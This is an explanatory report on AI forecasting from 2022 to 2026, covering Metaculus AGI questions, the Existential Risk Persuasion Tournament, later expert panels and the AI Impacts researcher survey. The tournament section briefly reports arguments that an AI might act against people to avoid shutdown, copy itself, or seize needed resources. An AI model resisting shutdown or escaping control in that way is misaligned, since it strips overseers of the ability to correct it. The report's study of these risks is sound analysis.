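# AI forecasting in 2023: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and shifting timelines

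## AI timelines and the Metaculus forecasts before and after GPT-4

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Four sources shaped the public debate in 2023 about timelines and the dangers of AI: the forecasting site Metaculus; the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and practised forecasters estimated threats to humanity; a survey of AI researchers by the project AI Impacts; and data from the research group Epoch on the computing power used to train AI models. Metaculus users can change their forecasts on any day, so the site has a running record of opinion through the months when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable language model, on 14 March 2023.

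Forecasters usually spread their belief over many years, and the usual summary is the median. For one forecaster, the median is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. For a group, it is the middle value when the members' forecasts are put in order. An average would be a poor summary because a few people who expect the event in the 2150s would make it decades later. The range around the median can be wide. In February 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, but forecasters put a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038.

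Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, but people disagree about nearly everything beyond that. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, without defining the term. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded by listing the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Alan Turing's imitation game to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and concluded that none is generally accepted. Two forecasts of "AGI" can differ by decades because the forecasters define it differently.

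### How Metaculus produces a forecast

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and enter a forecast. Users give a probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over possible dates for a date question. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. It has also computed a "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to users with good past results and pushes the result towards the extremes to offset human biases. The AGI dates that journalists and researchers quote are normally Community Predictions.

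Metaculus users compete for scores, not money. A poorly chosen scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a rule that sets the score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, reporting a probability *q* earns, on average, 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), or 0.2 + 0.6*q*. This is largest at *q* = 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain. Under a "proper" rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. For example, if the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the average becomes 0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*), which is largest at *q* = 0.8.

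Scoring users on their forecasts works well for questions about next month's election. But the AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, so a user who is badly wrong about the 2040s may never receive a bad score.

### The two AGI questions

The easier question, number 3479 on the site, concerns "weakly general" AI. It dates from January 2020, when the user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass:

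- a Turing test of the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award, in which judges exchange typed messages with people and programs and try to tell them apart;
- a score of at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret;
- a result at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
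- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and exploring all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A single unified system has to manage all four, so a bundle of specialised programs does not count. The developers can establish this with a demonstration or a credible statement. Metaculus leaves disputes to a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts.

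Question 5121, which opened in August 2020, sets a harder standard. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* holds a copy of the wording from March 2026. The system must

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
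- average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a collection called APPS, at the first attempt.

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

The dated forecasts only partly support the common account that GPT-4 shocked forecasters into much shorter timelines in 2023. *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gave a median of October 2031 for the stronger question, compared with mid-2057 a year earlier. The article is undated, but it quotes Microsoft researchers on GPT-4, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted it on 18 July 2023. It must therefore come from the four months after GPT-4's release, and the 2057 figure from the spring or early summer of 2022.

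*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the Metaculus medians for a date between those two points, 31 October 2022, when the XPT closed. The median for the stronger question was then 2040, so about 17 years of the 26-year fall had happened a month before ChatGPT's public release. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reports that on 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the median was roughly a decade away, or about 2033. ChatGPT and GPT-4 together can therefore account for at most nine years of the fall, and the readings are too sparse to divide those years between them.

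The pattern is sharper for the weaker question, whose median moved from October 2042 to 2028 before ChatGPT's release and only to about 2025 or 2026 afterwards.

Commenters on Leong's post discussed what had moved the forecasts in 2022. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed to an "inverted V" in the stronger question's history, in which the median drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped. Gwern named several possible causes from spring 2022, including Google's large language model PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, caption images and move a robot arm. But the drop seemed to begin in December 2021, before any of them. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month, and suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible explanation. This technique, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, was becoming known around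 then.

The rise during 2021 also makes the later fall look bigger than it was. On the weaker question, the median was about 2050 in early 2020, 2032 later that year, and 2047 by October 2021. A comparison from spring 2022 starts close to a peak, so part of the 26-year fall may be a return to earlier forecasts.

The paper on AI Impacts' October 2023 survey cites 2039 as the Metaculus date for 2023, but neither Metaculus question had that date in spring 2023. The figure is close to the stronger question's October 2022 forecast of 2040, so it may reflect a forecast from around the start of 2023. The survey's own respondents gave a median of 2047 for a much more demanding milestone.

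### From 2023 to 2026

After the spring of 2023 the medians stopped falling, and for long stretches they moved later.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring or early summer 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | just over two years away | about ten years away | Leong |
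| Between March and July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki (5121 only) |
| Mid-2026, after 15 May | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

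In mid-2026 both questions were still open, including the one that forecasters had once expected to resolve that January. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four weak tests as met, with only the Atari game left. But he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, and the question requires one system to pass every test. It also limits how many SAT exams the training data may contain, and it is hard to establish how many a model trained on much of the internet has seen.

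Developers also have little reason to enter a flagship model in a test on a 1980s video game under someone else's rules. The median is probably now partly a forecast of when somebody will bother to run the test, which would help explain why it kept moving later while the models improved. On the stronger question, the model car test is the most likely cause of delay because it is the only one of the four that needs a robot.

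The mid-2026 listing is older than GPT-6 Astra, and the medians may have moved again since.

### Objections to the numbers

Some critics doubt that changes in the median show forecasters changing their minds. The weaker question began with about 20 forecasters and had 747 by the time of The Decoder's article. In the spring of 2022, when its median dropped six years to 2036, the number of participants rose from 284 to 354 within a month. If the newcomers were enthusiasts who had just read some exciting papers, they could have moved the median earlier even if no existing forecaster changed their prediction. The extra weight given to recent forecasts would have strengthened the effect.

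Newcomers may have good reasons for their dates. Participation more than doubled between the 2023 article and October 2025, while the median forecast shifted to a date almost two years later, which suggests that a growing crowd does not always bring earlier dates. Settling the question for 2022 would require comparing the same people's forecasts before and after the drop, which a single combined number does not allow.

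A more theoretical criticism is that good forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. Let *P*ₜ be a forecaster's probability today that AGI will arrive by 2040. If the forecaster is consistent, then *P*ₜ = E[*P*ₜ₊₁], meaning that today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's. A forecaster who expects next year's models to make AGI seem closer should therefore raise the probability now. On this view, a crowd that shortens its timelines after every release has been ignoring news it could have predicted, and people who had followed language models since 2020 should not have been surprised by GPT-4.

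An anonymous commenter on Leong's post replied that most people couldn't tell real progress from hype until they could use the systems themselves. IBM's Watson had also come with grand promises. These people had only had the evidence for a few months, so a sharp update was reasonable.

Another reply is that the median's path was not predictable, since someone extrapolating in late 2021 would have expected later dates. In 2023 the commenter Gabe M fitted a straight line to the stronger question's whole record and found the median falling by 5.5 years per year. At that rate, the forecast date would equal the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the data from 2022 onwards fell by 16 years per year and reached that point on 31 October 2023. The question was still unresolved after both dates.

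A median date can move later without any change of opinion. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, the median always lies the same distance ahead, so each year without AGI moves the date one year later. A forecaster with this view who saw no news would have moved from October 2031 in 2023 to about late 2034 in mid-2026. The actual median in mid-2026 was November 2030, so a date that hardly moved over three years reflects a fair amount of news in favour of faster progress.

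The forecasts also fit poorly with each other. In March 2023 Metaculus users expected about 43 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but the median dates for the weaker and stronger AGI questions were about eight years apart. A superintelligent system should be able to pass the stronger question's tests, so the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence should be at least as long as the gap between the two AGI dates. The mismatch had shrunk by mid-2026 but remained, with 28 months expected to superintelligence and 38 months between the two AGI medians. Some of it may arise because different people answer each question and because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The mismatch is still a reason not to treat the dates as a single coherent forecast.

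A system could pass all four tests on either Metaculus list and still be unable to do most people's jobs. A handful of traders put the chance of this at 76% in *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold. But a forecasting site needs conditions that a judge can check, and a question about "real" general intelligence would end in an argument over words. Fixed tests also let readers compare one year's forecast with the next, though they make it harder to compare sources. On 31 October 2022, the XPT's practised forecasters had a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", against 2028 and 2040 for the two Metaculus questions. The XPT used its own list of tests, which Hadshar places between the two Metaculus lists in difficulty.

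### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

A small team can revise its forecasts faster than a crowd and can show its reasoning. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario "AI 2027", published three timeline updates in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

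The November revision was far larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Such an AI would be so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without it. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

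Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues derive a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI from these figures. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They then projected forward in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent trend in the AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. Extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

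The authors wrote the post in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions. They have only preliminary ideas about why their August model was so far off. The methods also share some inputs, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it may seem. The forecast is still much earlier than Metaculus's. In mid-2026 the site's users put only a 25% chance on the stronger AGI question resolving before late March 2028. The forecasts differ partly because those users had not seen METR's estimate, and partly because the Metaculus question requires an AI to build a model Ferrari, which AI research does not.

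## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. Metaculus users can enter a forecast without defending it, but the institute wanted people who disagreed about threats to humanity to argue for months, partly to find out whether their views would converge.

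The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The other 80 were experts: 32 in AI, 12 each in biological and nuclear risks, 9 in climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general. Two posts by Hadshar on the results swap the totals for superforecasters and experts, but there must have been more than 80 superforecasters because 88 answered the questions on AI risk.

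### How the tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then worked in teams. Superforecasters and experts met each other only in the later stages. Each team wrote a summary of the arguments behind its members' forecasts. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

Forecasts for 2050 or 2100 raise the same scoring problem as Metaculus's AGI questions, and, as Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, pointed out, good proxies for the outcome are hard to find. For forecasts beyond 2030 the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which works as follows:

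1. Each participant gives their own probability for the event.
2. They also predict what the superforecasters and the experts will say.
3. The organisers compare those predictions with the groups' actual forecasts, and the participants who came closest get the best scores.

The idea behind reciprocal scoring is that someone who has to guess the answer of a skilled, truth-seeking panel, without knowing which mistakes its members will make, can do no better than estimate the truth. If the panel's members reason the same way, everyone has an incentive to work out the right answer. In a randomised experiment, reciprocal scoring and ordinary scoring produced forecasts of similar accuracy.

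But that experiment could only use questions with known answers. The XPT's participants had also spent months reading each other's arguments, so they could learn which way the other side leaned. Someone who thought the chance of extinction was 50% could still score very well by predicting that everyone else would say 1%.

### What the forecasters said about AI

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these median probabilities for AI as the cause:

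| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was eight times as high. The superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. These ratios don't show what any individual believed, but they suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a disaster at all, and much less about whether a disaster would kill nearly everyone.

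The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4%, but they considered extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 or of 100 new researchers. Nuclear risk received more than AI only once, when the superforecasters divided a hypothetical $50 billion in the second survey.

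The groups also disagreed about timelines. The tests for "advanced AI" resembled Metaculus's harder list, but *Montezuma's Revenge* replaced the model car. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI experts. The 90% ranges were very wide, at 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts. A separate question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and AI experts at 9%, but only five AI experts answered, so one or two different people could have changed the result.

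The forecasts depended heavily on how the milestone was defined. Hadshar reports that in the follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, and they gave that a 3.8% chance by 2070. Yet they gave such growth a 3% chance of happening at any time before 2100. An event cannot be less likely in a longer period, so some of them must have given inconsistent forecasts.

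The participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five AI experts were in that group. If people who are good at predicting other forecasters are also good at predicting the future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. But the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters, and were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so they may have scored higher because they know each other well.

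### The arguments on each side

Participants who gave low probabilities often began by arguing that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. People would also defend themselves, and AI could strengthen their defences. These participants doubted that an AI would have any ill intent, and some thought that an AI that needed resources might look for them in space. They expected regulators to act and operators to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious.

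The worried side replied that an AI without ill intent might still act against people to stop them shutting it down, or pursue its goal so hard that it used up resources they need to live. Teams listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible means, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. They also thought companies would hand critical systems over to AI because it would run them much more efficiently. Safety work was growing, but they thought it was falling behind AI development.

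The teams also argued about timelines, mainly about whether "scaling laws" (the regular improvements seen when models are trained with more data and computing power) would continue to hold. The sceptics thought progress might need new breakthroughs, and pointed to the poor record of past predictions about AI. Others answered that recent progress had beaten expectations.

Timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk, most of which was about what happens after AGI arrives. In the follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

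### Why months of debate changed so few minds

The debate brought superforecasters closer to each other. The spread of their predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who weighed the evidence and updated on it. It is less so if people have limited powers of reasoning and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

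The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who honestly expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should also give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because participants had months to learn what the others thought.

Participants offered more ordinary explanations. One recalled that superforecasters and experts began to exchange views only after months of work, when people were tired and no longer had to post in the forum. Another said they had never changed their mind in a written comment thread and had wanted video calls to discuss the disagreements. Others suspected that strong team identities made people stubborn. The tournament also lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters, so the experts who stayed to the end may have been unusually committed to their views.

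The institute tested some of these explanations in a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the project brought together 11 AI-risk sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. This time the participants had video calls. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good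 explanation for their disagreement.

The participants then searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift opinions about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

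A numerical example in the study helps show why the effect is so small. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. The sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37% if it does and falls to 0.41% if it does not. These figures are consistent with the original 1%, because 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1. Rosenberg and colleagues count a question like this as fairly informative, yet even if the warning sign appears, the sceptic's estimate stays far below 20%.

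The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for this century suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

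### Objections to the sample and the questions

The institute recruited experts by contacting organisations, university departments and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major threat. The experts' 3% estimate may partly reflect who was willing to spend months on a tournament about human extinction. The institute warns in its report that the experts who signed up do not represent their fields. The superforecasters are also an unusual group, and their record is little evidence of how well they can forecast technology or events decades away.

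In a survey of the public, the institute asked some people for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds of the form "1 in X". The estimates given as odds were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, roughly the difference between 1% and 1 in 100 million. People who see a percentage may think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. The odds version also listed examples of rare events, which may have affected the answers.

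An employee of the institute, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic answered that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would be enormous. The superforecasters' answers give the employee some support. They put extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so the percentage format did not stop them from giving tiny numbers. There is no similar evidence for the experts' 3%, and the obvious way to get it would be to repeat the experiment with AI specialists.

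### The first forecasts to resolve

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

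| AI question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result, from July 2025, was the biggest surprise. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. The superforecasters get (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. The experts had thought the event almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which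 would have scored 0.25.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because of their forecasts on climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts had forecast faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

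Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants could not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

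The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the scores helped little, because accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. The AI experts' better results on AI are some reason to take their timelines more seriously, but they come from only four questions, which all depended on the same rapid progress in language models. Predicting an exam score is also a different task from predicting whether AI will kill people. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

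### The institute's expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it describes in *Introducing LEAP*. For some questions, members predict what the panel itself will later conclude. The institute revised its first report on the panel after critics found an error in how it had presented one of these questions.

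The panel's AGI question also has this form. The question is whether most members will agree before 2100 that a commercial AI system outperforms a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave it 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

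These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a later date than the experts. They no longer do, though the test and many of the people are different. The superforecasters also expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts do.

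In May and June 2026 the panel forecast the risk of an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports separate forecasts for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then, the median is 10%. The XPT's AI experts had given 12% without assuming either scenario, so the newer panel comes close to their estimate only if progress is very fast. Its members think smaller disasters are much more likely. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050.

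Most of the panel does not expect explosive economic growth, even if AI progresses rapidly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers June and July 2026, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 under the fast scenario, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The XPT's follow-up survey had used 15% global growth as its threshold for transformative AI.

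## The AI Impacts survey of October 2023

The XPT's forecasts on AI risk came from about 30 AI specialists, and some of its timeline forecasts came from fewer than ten. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It received 2,778 responses between 5 and 24 October, from 15% of those with a working email address. AI Impacts estimated that a typical respondent needed 16 minutes, far less time than the XPT took.

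*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reported the results in a January 2024 preprint. The journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, followed in October 2025 under the same title.

The questions were nearly identical to those of two earlier surveys, in 2016 and in the summer of 2022. The 2022 and 2023 surveys show opinion shortly before ChatGPT's release and almost a year after it. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The wider sample in 2023 probably explains little of the change, because authors from those two conferences gave a date for human-level AI within about three months of everyone else's.

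### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways, and each respondent saw only one. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

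For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers turn these into a single date in three steps:

1. They fit a gamma curve *F*(*t*) to each person's three points. It gives the probability that the milestone has arrived by year *t*, and it rises smoothly from 0 towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set its shape, and the researchers choose them to make the squared gaps between the curve and the answers as small as possible.
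2. They average the curves of all *n* respondents year by year, so the group's probability for year *t* is [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*.
3. They look up the year in which this average reaches 50%.

The survey's headline date of 2047 is the year by which respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%, which makes it different from the median forecasts of Metaculus and the XPT. It does not mean that half of AI researchers expect HLMI by 2047. If three respondents gave HLMI a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2047, the average would be (95 + 45 + 10) / 3 = 50%, so the survey's date would be 2047 even though only one of the three thought HLMI was more likely than not by then.

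Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data for AI Impacts and found that some of the fitted curves matched respondents' answers very poorly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points. One respondent had given a 90% chance where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the overall dates. Replacing the average with the median made a much bigger difference, because a confident minority pulls the average above the median in the early years and a sceptical minority pulls it below in later years.

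### What changed after ChatGPT

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, but it had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so it is a much less stable measure.

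Respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11. The dates moved one year earlier on average. Because the second survey took place about a year after the first, the average expected wait shrank by about two years.

This change is still small next to the 13-year shift for HLMI. Between the two surveys, researchers revised their forecasts for distant, general abilities much more than their forecasts for particular tasks. The average date for automating the job of AI researcher also moved about 22 years closer, counting only respondents who named a year for a 50% chance and leaving out the most extreme answers.

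### Two framing effects

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Jobs consist of tasks, so full automation of labor (FAOL) should arrive no later than HLMI. But respondents' combined forecast for FAOL was 69 years later than for HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about HLMI and FAOL differ. Only people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about FAOL first considered four specific occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have counted physical work as part of an "occupation"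 but not of a "task", or may have answered about adoption rather than feasibility despite the instructions.

Respondents also seem not to have had a worked-out picture of HLMI. They put it at 2047, three years before the date they gave for solving one long-standing problem in mathematics, which HLMI would presumably have to be able to do.

The second framing effect comes from the form of the question. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and said how many years it would be until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half were given fixed years and estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The fixed-probability form produced a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the fixed-year form produced a 50% chance within 34 years. The researchers weight the two forms equally because they do not know which is more accurate.

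The 17-year difference between the two forms of the question is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys, but the shift is still informative because both surveys used both forms. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. The survey is better evidence that timelines shortened than it is for any particular year.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and merges the answers with equal weight. Using medians, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates and leaving out the 50% date, to make clear that the probability is spread over many years. He also shows that respondents disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1% and another quarter putting it above 60%.

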